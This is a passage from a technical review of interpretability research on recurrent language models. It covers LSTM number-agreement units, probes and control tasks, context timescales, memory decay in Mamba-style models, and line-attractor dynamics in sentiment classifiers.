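The two accounts may describe different errors. Lakretz and colleagues generated their sentences from 20 nouns, while Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia, where the number of a subject can be hard to determine. Linzen and colleagues had found errors on "aircraft", which can be singular or plural, and on compounds such as "conservation refugees". An LSTM could encode the wrong number for such subjects from the start. The probes also read whole layers, which mix number units with short-range units, so a probe can fail even when the two number units hold the correct value.

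Giulianelli and colleagues then used the probes to change the state. They stopped the LSTM after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the hidden and cell states a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe, the step is

new state = old state + 0.5 × (y − p) × w

Here y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the probe's probability that the subject is plural, and w is the probe's weight vector. If the subject is plural and p is 0.4, the step adds 0.3w to the state. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

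| Test sentences from Gulordava and colleagues | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The figures without the change are slightly below those of Gulordava and colleagues, possibly because theirs are averages over five models. The probabilities of the other words changed little. Probes at later words also became more accurate, including those for the gates, which the experimenters had not changed directly.

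Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect on verb prediction very large, but the gain from 78.1% to 85.4% on the 41 original sentences amounts to only three sentences. The 369 nonsense sentences give better evidence, with about 18 more correct. The method can't repair the LSTM in ordinary use, because someone has to supply the right answer for each sentence. It is useful as a test of whether the LSTM uses the information that the probe reads, and the results suggest that the LSTM does. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report results for steps of the same size in random directions, which would have been a helpful control.

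### Tracing influence through the gates

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same LSTM and generated sentences without removing units. They first averaged the embeddings of a noun's singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys", to create a subject with no grammatical number. They then moved the embedding gradually from this average to that of the real word and measured how sensitive the LSTM's choice was along the way, defining the choice as the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's.

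The chain rule of calculus splits this sensitivity among all the paths from the subject to the verb. Suppose raising the input by 1 raises A by 2 and B by 1. Suppose also that raising A by 1 raises the score difference by 3, while raising B by 1 lowers it by 1. The path through A then contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the path through B contributes 1 × (−1) = −1, for a total of 5.

With one noun between subject and verb, the LSTM has 6,946 paths at the level of whole gates and states. The same path always carried the most positive influence. It goes through the candidate and the cell state of the first layer, enters the second layer through its candidate, and then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. Of the 650 units in that cell state, the two most influential were the number units that Lakretz and colleagues had found by ablation, a quite different method.

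This path carries 10% of the positive influence when the subject is singular and 5% when it is plural, and the share falls further when an adverb follows the noun. These are large shares for one path among thousands, but most of the positive influence flows through other paths, even though Lu and colleagues describe agreement as concentrated primarily on this one.

They also tested the paths by replacing gates and candidates with their average values over all sentences.

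| What the LSTM still computes | One noun in between | One noun and an adverb in between |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's path | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the intervening noun's path | 93% | 99% |

In the last row, the LSTM makes fewer errors without the attractor's path, which shows that the attractor causes errors through a path of the same kind as the subject's. The other rows are better evidence that the subject's path is necessary than that it is sufficient. Even the evidence for necessity is less specific than it looks, because averaging the subject's candidates blocks every path through them, not just the main one.

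Unlike Lakretz and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that both number units had a strong influence whatever the number of the subject, and that the units also mattered most when the verb came directly after the subject. The different measures could explain the disagreement. Accuracy changes only when the wrong verb scores higher than the right one. If the right verb leads by 5 points and a number unit supplies 2 of them, removing the unit leaves a lead of 3 and accuracy stays at 100%. Ablation then shows no effect, even though the influence measure shows a large one. Lu and colleagues also point out that a value of zero may not be neutral, which is why they used averages.

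### What a probe shows

Probes helped to find unit 1150, the short-range code and the origin of some errors, but a successful probe can be misleading. Giulianelli and colleagues could predict the verb's number from the second layer's gates with about 86% accuracy when the LSTM chose correctly. This doesn't mean that the gates store number. The singular unit's input gate opens for "boy" and stays nearly closed for "boys", so a probe can infer the number from how open the gate is.

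A probe may also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned a random label to each word in the vocabulary, so that every occurrence of "dog" might have label 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

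ELMo is a set of word representations from an LSTM that reads text in both directions. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted parts of speech from ELMo with 97.3% accuracy and random labels with 92.8% accuracy. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but scored 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26 points.

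Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

Right after "boy", a probe for the subject's number could succeed by learning a list of singular and plural nouns. Success after the attractor "cars" is more interesting, but the LSTM might have kept the identity of "boy" and not just its number. To test this, one could give each noun a random label and train a second probe to recover the subject's label after "cars". If this probe failed while the number probe succeeded, the LSTM would have kept the subject's number but not its identity.

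Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested it was selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. The labels depend on the word, and a model's state usually contains information about the word.

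Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test a specific alternative explanation. The probes on two transformers in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state was. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

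According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation really encodes the property. To learn whether the model uses the property, an experimenter still has to change the state, as Giulianelli and colleagues did.

### From single units back to sentences

Someone testing only natural sentences would probably have missed the singular unit. Lakretz and colleagues repeated their ablations on Linzen's natural sentences, which mix many constructions. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 75.3% without the plural unit, but by less than 10% without the singular unit, too little to appear in their table. Removing the singular unit mainly affects sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun, where accuracy drops by 33 points. If such sentences made up a quarter of a test set and nothing else changed, average accuracy would fall by only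 about 8 points.

The controlled sentences showed where the LSTM needed a special mechanism, and the two number units explained much of how it handled those cases. But these units alone don't explain how it handles the easy sentences, since ablating either one hardly affects the LSTM's performance on them. To explain the easy sentences, Lakretz and colleagues had to describe a group of units, and the sentence-level plots showed that this group followed the latest noun.

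These units vary between trained models. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. In 19 of them, the most important unit stored the subject's grammatical number until the verb. In 7 of these 19, that unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs, so a model does not need a separate unit for each. They also found units that did the same for grammatical gender.

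A mechanism with so few units should have trouble with two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the LSTM has to keep track of "boy" until "knows" and, in between, "farmer" until "watches". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that it would fail on the inner verb, "watches", even though the outer verb is further from its subject. It did, scoring below chance on the difficult sentences. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

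The second code explains why the LSTM did worse than guessing. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) points out that once the long-range units are tracking the outer subject, only the short-range units remain for the inner one. In this sentence, the short-range units favour the plural because the latest noun before "watches" is "fathers".

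## How long earlier text affects each unit

The number units held one fact about a sentence for a few words, but the agreement task does not show how far back an LSTM uses text when it reads a whole article. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* by damaging the earlier text and recording how much worse the model's predictions became.

### Removing and shuffling earlier words

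The researchers trained three-layer LSTMs on intact text from the Penn Treebank or WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They changed the text only at test time and averaged each result over three models with different random seeds.

In the simplest experiment, the LSTM received only the last n tokens before the word it had to predict. With 13 tokens, its perplexity was 25% higher than with the full text. The gap shrank to 1% at about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on Wikipedia, hence the usual summary of "about 200 tokens". Models of different sizes had different perplexities, but these rose in the same pattern as the text was shortened.

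Words varied widely around the average. Determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 tokens. Words that occurred at least 800 times in the training text depended on about the last 50, and rarer words on more than 200.

To test whether word order matters, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the LSTM 300 tokens of context and shuffled 20 neighbouring tokens at various distances. This hurt its predictions much only within the most recent 20 tokens, or about one sentence. Shuffling or reversing all the text more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect. Replacing that text with random text did raise the loss, so the LSTM was using the distant words but hardly their order.

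It also seems to retain the rough topic rather than particular words. The table shows how much perplexity on the Penn Treebank rose for words that had already appeared in the text.

| Where the word had appeared | Without any text beyond 50 tokens | Without the word's earlier occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 tokens | about 3.5% | almost 9% |
| Only further back | 12% | 2% |

For a word that had appeared only far back, its own earlier occurrence mattered much less than the rest of the distant text.

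Khandelwal and colleagues point out that all these losses are upper bounds, because the LSTM was never trained on damaged text. They cite another LSTM, trained with restricted context, whose perplexity was only about 8% higher with 13 tokens of context than with the full text. Part of the 25% rise may therefore come from the model's lack of training on truncated text rather than from the missing words.

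### Timing a single unit

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) looked for the units that carry earlier text, which a loss for the whole model doesn't show. They studied the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, the same model that contains the number units. They adapted a method from brain research in which two groups of people follow the same part of a story after different beginnings, and researchers measure how long each brain region takes to respond in the same way in both groups.

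Chien and colleagues took 77 sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina* and split each at a comma followed by "and". The part before the split had more than 10 words and the part after it more than 25. Because the LSTM was trained on Wikipedia, they used only sentences that it predicted reasonably well. The LSTM read the second part after its original beginning, and again after each of 30 random segments from elsewhere in the novel. The input is identical from the split onwards, so any difference in a unit's value there must come from the earlier text.

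Here is how one unit might behave, with invented values and two random contexts instead of 30:

| Words since the split | After the true context | After random context 1 | After random context 2 | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average difference falls from 0.9 to 0.1. It is halfway there, at 0.5, after two words, so the unit's processing timescale is 2. Chien and colleagues first fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the differences, which reduces the influence of noise. (Their printed formula uses half the total fall, here 0.4, as the level to reach, which would give a timescale of 3. The two versions agree when the difference falls to zero.)

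In the second layer, 635 of the 650 units had measurable timescales. About 70% had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7 words. The activations of some of the slowest units still differed strongly after more than 20 shared words. Timescales from Wikipedia sentences correlated well with those from the novel (r = 0.82), and splitting sentences at the fifteenth token instead of at "and" gave similar results (r = 0.83).

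A timescale describes how fast a unit's difference falls, not how much of the effect remains. If the difference drops from 0.9 to 0.5 within one word and then stays there, the timescale is very short, even though more than half of the effect persists. Chien and colleagues excluded units whose difference grew when the shared text began, and some of these may have responded to the earlier text with a delay.

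Short timescales in most units are compatible with a model that uses 200 tokens. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, examined an LSTM with the same design as Khandelwal's and estimated each unit's memory from its average forget gate f:

T = −1 / log f

T is the number of tokens it takes a stored value to fall to about 37% of its original size if nothing renews it. A gate value of 0.9 gives a T of 9.5 tokens. More than 90% of the units had a T below 10, but the highest values were about 150. A few units with a high T could therefore carry most of the information about distant text.

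Mahto and colleagues tested this idea in a modified LSTM, fixing the timescales of the second layer before training. They then set 50 units at a time to zero. Removing units with timescales of 20 to 300 tokens harmed predictions of rare words the most, while removing the fastest units harmed predictions of very common words the most. This agrees with the finding that rare words need more context and adds evidence about which units supply that context.

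Chien and colleagues also repeated their measurement after shuffling the words in the true beginning of the sentence instead of replacing them. They found similar timescales for most units either way and concluded that the units largely reflect which words were present, not their order. But a unit that reflected only which words were present would have the same value after the true beginning and after its shuffled version, so there would be no difference whose duration they could measure. Fast units may give similar results simply because both changes alter the last few words before the split.

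Some units, nearly all of them slow, had longer timescales when the words were replaced than when they were shuffled. Chien and colleagues take this as a sign that these units need coherent text to maintain a memory. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that replacing words has a longer-lasting effect than reordering them, as Khandelwal and colleagues found for the whole model.

### Controllers and integrators

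Chien and colleagues tested whether slow units play a special part by examining the weights that connect each unit's hidden state to its layer's gates. They counted a weight as strong if it lay more than five standard deviations from the average for its unit. Only 258 of the 845,000 weights to input and forget gates were strong. Slower units tended to have more strong weights (r = 0.31), and unit 1150, the syntax unit, had the most.

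To find a densely connected group, Chien and colleagues treated the 258 largest weights as links and removed every unit with fewer than k links, repeating this until every remaining unit had at least k links to the others. Suppose units A, B and C are all linked to each other and D is linked only to A. With k = 2, D is removed and the other three remain. In the LSTM, the highest k that left any units was 5. Chien and colleagues call the units that remained at this k "controllers" because they connect strongly to the gates that determine what other units keep.

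Chien and colleagues then mapped the layer, placing units with similar outgoing weights close together. The controllers were scattered around the edge, so each had an unusual pattern of connections. Several very slow units, which they call integrators, lay near the centre, with patterns close to the average. The map doesn't show that these units accumulate context, which the name suggests, because a unit with no distinctive connections would also lie near the centre.

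The ablation test is more informative. Chien and colleagues set nine controllers or ten integrators to zero and recorded the probability that the LSTM gave to the correct next word. They compared the drop in this probability with the drop from removing the same number of random units in the layer. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference between the two average changes divided by their spread.

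| Units removed | All words | Last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | More harmful than random units (−4.85) | Less harmful (0.67) |
| Integrators | Less harmful than random units (2.50) | Slightly more harmful (−0.34) |

Chien and colleagues conclude that controllers support prediction in general, while integrators help at the end of a sentence, where the most context has built up. The evidence for the integrators is fairly weak (p = 0.017). The d of −4.85 could reflect only a modest change in probability, so it doesn't show that the LSTM lost most of its accuracy. The researchers calculated the spread across 100 batches of 1,000 tokens each. Averaging over so many tokens makes the spread small, which makes d large.

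It is also unclear why removing units that supposedly control the rest of the layer should harm predictions of the last word less than removing random units does. A word's position is only a rough guide to how much context it needs, since many final words depend mainly on the word or two before them. One could instead measure how much each word's probability falls when the LSTM loses its distant context, and see whether removing integrators harms predictions of the same words.

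The overall distribution of timescales held up better in other models than the connections did.

| Model | Correlation between timescale and strong connections | Integrators found |
|---|---|---|
| Word LSTM, 650 units per layer | 0.31 | Yes |
| Character LSTM, 1,024 units per layer | 0.24 | No |
| Word GRU, 650 units per layer | −0.10 | No |
| Word LSTM, 100 units per layer | −0.05 | Yes |

All four models had many fast units and a few slow ones. In the character LSTM, over 63% of units had timescales under 3 characters, and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. The slowest had a timescale of 50 characters, perhaps ten words. An undertrained version of the GRU had even fewer slow units than the trained one, which suggests that slow units develop gradually during training. The GRU and the small LSTM are weak tests of the connection results because their perplexities were high, at 118 and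 99, compared with about 52 for Gulordava's best models.

### Why the number units look fast

The two number units had timescales of only about 3 words, much shorter than those of the slowest units in the layer. Yet Lakretz and colleagues had described them as long-range, since they store a subject's grammatical number until its verb. The syntax unit had a timescale of about 7 words.

Both findings can be correct because a number unit needs to hold its value only until the verb appears. In "The girl kicked the ball, and the boy caught it", which resembles an example from Chien and colleagues, the verb for "girl" comes before the split, and "boy" soon supplies a new number. The unit no longer needs information about "girl", so a short timescale here shows that it clears old information promptly. It doesn't show how long the unit could hold a subject's number when the verb hasn't yet appeared.

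Averaging can hide the sentences in which a unit retains information for longer. Suppose the difference starts at 1 in every sentence, disappears within two words in 60% of them, and stays at 1 for nine words in the other 40%. The average falls to 0.4 after two words, so the timescale is at most 2, even though the unit often retains information for much longer.

"Long-range" also refers to modest distances in research on agreement. In the test sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, an average of 3.6 to 4.5 words, depending on the language, separated the two words that had to agree. That is longer than the distance between neighbouring words, but far shorter than 200 tokens.

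A unit's timescale therefore depends on the sentences used to measure it. It averages over everything the unit had to do in those sentences, whereas Lakretz and colleagues wrote sentences in which it had to remember grammatical number. To connect the two results, one could split sentences between the subject and the verb and change only whether the subject is singular or plural. If the number units work as described, the difference in those units should last until the verb, however many words intervene.

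### What survives a full stop

In another version of the experiment, Chien and colleagues used 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from *Anna Karenina*. The LSTM read the second sentence of each pair after either the true first sentence or a random one. Most units now had timescales near zero. These units seem to discard earlier context when a new sentence begins, including context they would have kept if a comma and "and" had joined the two sentences.

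A likely explanation is that Gulordava and colleagues shuffled the sentences in their Wikipedia training text, so the sentence before a full stop normally had nothing to do with the one after it. Remembering the earlier sentence could not help the LSTM predict the next words, and might have made its predictions worse.

LSTMs do not have to reset at full stops. Khandelwal's models, which were trained on connected articles, used about 150 tokens of preceding newspaper text, or roughly seven sentences. Mahto and colleagues tested more directly how training text affects memory by training the same LSTM design on newspaper text and on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before it. Timescales varied widely in the model trained on newspaper text but clustered around half a token in the one trained on artificial text. Retraining Gulordava's LSTM on the same sentences in their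 original order could show how far shuffling explains its reset at full stops.

The LSTM supports very little interpretation beyond single sentences. An average of its state over a document would mostly summarise separate sentences rather than track an evolving topic or argument. A few units may still carry information from one sentence to the next, since the reset affected most units but not all, and a timescale near zero doesn't mean that every trace is gone. A probe trained to identify the previous sentence's topic could test this. The results on subjects and verbs are unaffected because they concern single sentences.

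### Memory in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet

In newer recurrent layers, an analyst can calculate how much of a token's contribution remains at a later token by multiplying the forget-gate values between them. With a constant gate value of 0.87, for example, about half remains after five tokens.

This half-life differs from Chien's timescale. *DAMI* (2026) notes that the product leaves out interference from later tokens. Gated DeltaNet also erases part of an old value when a similar key arrives, so the value may disappear sooner than it would through the forget gate alone. But the model may also write the same information again or pass it to another layer, which the half-life of a single head would not measure.

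Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found widely varying decay rates in one small recurrent model. In six of the 15 heads in the model's matrix state, a stored value falls to 37% within 1 to 3 tokens, and in the other nine it takes 5 to 322. The heads have identical designs, so training must have produced the difference. Wang trained only one copy of the model and did not remove the slow heads, so it is not known whether the model uses them for long-range prediction.

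Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, carried out such an ablation on the seven-billion-parameter model Falcon Mamba. They gave it lists of up to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model recalled facts at the beginning and end of the list better than those in the middle. To find channels that might preserve the first facts, the researchers multiplied together the decay factors over the whole list. They selected channels in which more than 70% of the state entries kept at least 70% of their starting value.

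Most of these channels were in a few layers, especially layer 17. When the researchers set the decay factors of the selected channels to zero at the first fact, recall of that fact dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. This is better evidence for specialised long-term memory than the decay rates alone, though recalling items from a list is a much narrower task than predicting ordinary text.

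Long memory can also be a fault. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) compared a model's predictions from a full text with its predictions when the beginning was removed. Unlike Khandelwal's measurement, this comparison counts any change in the predictions, even if they don't get worse. When a Mamba-2 model trained on 2,048 tokens at a time read texts of 8,192 tokens, its final predictions still depended heavily on the first few tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu link this to the model's poor performance on texts longer than those it was trained on.

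They trained the model for 500 more steps, starting each text from the model's state after an unrelated one. This greatly reduced the influence of the earliest tokens and let the model handle much longer texts. As with Gulordava's shuffled sentences, each passage followed irrelevant text, and in this case the model improved by learning to rely on that text less.

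## Document sentiment as a running total in the hidden state

A network that judges a review only after its last word has to remember praise from the first sentence, so it must retain more than Gulordava's language model, which dropped most earlier context at each full stop. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how recurrent networks do this. They trained an LSTM, a GRU, a simple recurrent network and an update-gate network (which uses a single gate to blend the old state with a candidate new state) to classify texts as positive or negative, separately on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

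The method treats the hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. It examines where the point moves as the network reads, and where the point stays if no more words arrive.

### From many units to one line

Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. They ran it on 1,000 test reviews, collected all the hidden states, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spread over many more directions, so the simple structure came from training.

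In a plot of the top two directions, each review started near the middle. Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

Two mechanisms could produce this plot. The LSTM might have two resting states, one for each sentiment label, and settle into one of them after enough words. Or it might have a continuous line of resting states and stay wherever the words moved it. Only the line would let it keep a running total, in which a mildly positive review stays mildly positive and a later complaint subtracts from earlier praise.

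To find the resting states, the researchers searched for fixed points, which the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. The search minimises

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

Here F is the network's update rule and N is the number of units. The researchers started from many states that the LSTM had visited, adjusted each one to make q smaller, and accepted the result if q was below 10⁻⁸. At that threshold, a unit typically changes by at most 0.0001 per step, so it would move less than 0.02 in 175 steps even if it always drifted in the same direction.

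They found about 500 fixed points for each type of network. The LSTM's fixed points lay along a curve instead of in two clusters, which supports the idea that it keeps a running total. When the researchers started the LSTM from states it had visited and gave it no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The curve also ran in the same direction as the output weights, so movement along it changes the prediction. This alignment is weaker evidence for a running total, because any successful classifier has to separate its final states along those weights.

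### Eigenvalues and time constants

To see how long a word's effect lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point h* with a linear system:

d(t) = J d(t−1) + K x(t)

The vector d is the state's displacement from h*. The recurrent Jacobian J gives how much a small change in one unit's current value changes each unit's next value, and the input Jacobian K does the same for a small change in the input. A word x therefore adds K x to the state, and k tokens later its effect is Jᵏ K x.

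Most directions change when J is applied, but along an eigenvector J only stretches or shrinks the displacement (or flips its sign). The factor is the eigenvalue, λ. Take an invented network with two units and

J = [0.75, 0.24; 0.24, 0.75]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If both units rise by the same amount, J multiplies the displacement by 0.99. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, J multiplies it by 0.51.

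Suppose a word raises unit 1 by 0.2 and does not affect unit 2. This equals a shared rise of 0.1 in both units, plus opposing changes of +0.1 in unit 1 and −0.1 in unit 2. Ten tokens later, the shared rise is still 0.09 and the opposing changes have almost vanished. Both units now store the word's effect almost equally, although the word did not change unit 2 at first.

An eigenvalue can be converted into a time constant τ by writing the same decay in two ways:

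λᵗ = e^(−t/τ), so τ = 1 / |log|λ||

Mahto and colleagues used this formula for forget gates, but here it describes a direction across all the units instead of a single unit. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so a direction's eigenvalue has to be very close to 1 for the first word to matter at the end.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Share of the effect left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
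| 0.999 | About 1,000 tokens | 84% |
| 0.99 | About 100 tokens | 17% |
| 0.9 | About 9.5 tokens | Almost nothing |

In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. Activity along nearly all the others decayed much faster. The slowest direction ran along the line of fixed points, as a running total requires. The researchers used a separate word-counting classifier to choose positive, negative and neutral words. Positive and negative words pushed the state opposite ways along the slowest direction, and neutral words had almost no effect.

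A theorem usually justifies studying a nonlinear system through its linear approximation, but it excludes fixed points with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. A perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue because a state displaced along the line stays where it is. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes this problem but adds that it has caused little trouble in practice.

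### How closely the linear model follows the LSTM

To test the approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed each next state twice, once with the full LSTM and once with the linear model at the nearest fixed point. The difference was typically about 10% of the length of the true next state.

This sounds accurate, but a state with a long memory may change little from one word to the next. If a word usually changes the state by 15%, predicting no change would give an error of 15%. The linear model's error should therefore be compared with the size of the change as well as the size of the state.

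The errors also accumulate. When the researchers ran the linear model over many tokens, its path diverged from the LSTM's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. A linear system can do most of the task, since one trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, but the one extracted from the LSTM can't replace it. The line attractor is more useful as evidence of the kind of calculation the LSTM performs than for predicting how it will classify a particular review.

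The same structure appeared in nearly all combinations of network and data, although the simple network trained on Yelp also oscillated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mainly count positive and negative words. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each word and ignores word order, shows how well such counting alone can predict sentiment.

| Test accuracy | Yelp | IMDB | Treebank |
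|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Simple network | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate network | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On Yelp, the three gated networks were about two points more accurate than the bag of words, so they must do something besides add up words. On IMDB, all four networks did worse than the bag of words, and on the Treebank the results were mixed. The running total thus accounts for most of the networks' accuracy, but it would give the wrong answer for phrases such as "not bad".

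### How "not" changes the next word

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) studied a GRU trained on Yelp reviews to find what a running total leaves out. When they shuffled the words of each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about four points, to roughly that of a bag-of-words model.

They first built an artificial language in which words had values from −2 to +2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four words' values. They trained a GRU to output the running total after every word. The GRU developed a line attractor, and ordinary words moved its hidden state along this line. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line, where the GRU responded differently to the next word. The state stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and for four after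 "not", matching the rules.

Real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian K. This shows whether reading a word changes the GRU's response to the words that follow. Most words changed K very little, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot. So did "worst", "zero" and "two", which are less obvious modifiers. "Zero" makes sense in reviews because it often comes before "stars".

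The states after these modifiers lay mostly in a plane at right angles to the line attractor, and two directions accounted for 96.2% of their variance. States after words like "not" lay in one part of the plane and states after words like "extremely" in another. After a modifier, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 tokens. Its displacement from the line decayed with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other, so about 10% of the slower component remains ten tokens after "not".

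Contextual decomposition scores "not bad" as a phrase, while the running-total account describes how each word changes the hidden state. "Not" adds little to the total, but it moves the state to a place where "bad" raises the total instead of lowering it.

The researchers tested the account by removing the state's component in the modifier directions after every token. The GRU no longer handled "not" and "extremely" properly but still added up ordinary words, and accuracy on the test reviews fell. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The 2019 study had no comparable intervention, so the evidence that the network uses the modifier directions is more direct than the evidence that it uses the line.

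They also added modifiers to a bag-of-words classifier. In the fuller versions, each word has extra weights that apply after a modifier and fade with distance. Suppose "good" has a weight of +1 and an extra weight of −2 after "not", with a time constant of 4.3 tokens. Then "good" contributes 1 − 2 × 0.79, or about −0.6, directly after "not" and about +0.4 five tokens after it.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
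|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With extra weights after modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With extra weights for the beginning and end as well | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the fullest version closed 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. On IMDB there was almost no gap, and the extended classifier did better than the GRU but worse than an LSTM that scored 91.59%. This LSTM did far better than the one in the 2019 study, so the earlier IMDB networks may have been poorly trained.

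The extended classifier learned its weights from the reviews instead of copying them from the GRU. Its accuracy shows that modifiers of this kind are useful, but two equally accurate models can still classify many reviews differently. Comparing the two models' predictions on reviews with negations, including the ones they misclassify, would better test whether the GRU treats modifiers the same way.

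The last improvement in the table comes from another effect that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found in the GRU. The GRU's initial state lies off the line and acts like the word "extremely", so it gives the first words extra weight. Removing this component led to 68 more errors on the test reviews, lowering accuracy by 0.17 points, while removing random directions had no effect.

The last words also influence the prediction more, because part of each word's effect fades over the next 50 tokens or so. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review to let this part fade lowered the test set score by only 0.05 points. The effect may be related to the way "Wonderful" at the end of a text misled Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers, but those classifiers were harmed far more, and they took a language model's state as input.

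### More than two classes

A network needs to store only one number for two classes, the balance between them. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied what happens with more than two classes in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*.

A network that sorts news into three topics needs only two running totals, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 1, for example, give the same probabilities as 5, 3 and 3. In general, N − 1 totals are enough for N classes. In networks trained on three news topics, the fixed points formed a rough triangle with one corner for each topic. The word "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, while most words barely moved it. With four topics, the fixed points formed a tetrahedron.

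The eigenvalues were consistent with these shapes. Networks with three topics had two slow directions, and networks with four topics had three. Effects in the remaining directions faded within a few tokens.

For ratings from one to five stars, the networks used a plane, even though the ratings seem to lie on a single scale. One dimension roughly followed how positive a word was and the other how strong it was. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of a weaker word such as "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A single total could not separate a review full of neutral words from one whose strong praise and strong criticism cancel out.

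If a text can have several labels at once, the network also needs a separate total of the evidence for each. The state therefore moved in a plane again in networks that labelled comments for "admiration" and "approval" independently. In an artificial version of this task, the fixed points formed a square. The results on real data matched the artificial version only after Aitken and colleagues balanced the data.

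Counting how often each word appeared in each class, and finding the main patterns in the table of counts, was enough to predict the number of dimensions without looking inside the network. This prediction is a good test because it could easily have failed. Its success also means that the geometry reflects the data as much as the network. A classifier that only counted words would need the same number of totals, so the geometry alone does not show how the network handles phrases. The number of dimensions also depends on training settings, since stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) reduced it.

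### Requests to a voice assistant

More recent work suggests that the triangles and tetrahedra are not universal. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) applies the same analysis to small networks that sort voice assistant requests, such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison", by intent. Its first dataset, SNIPS, has seven intents with roughly equal numbers of examples.

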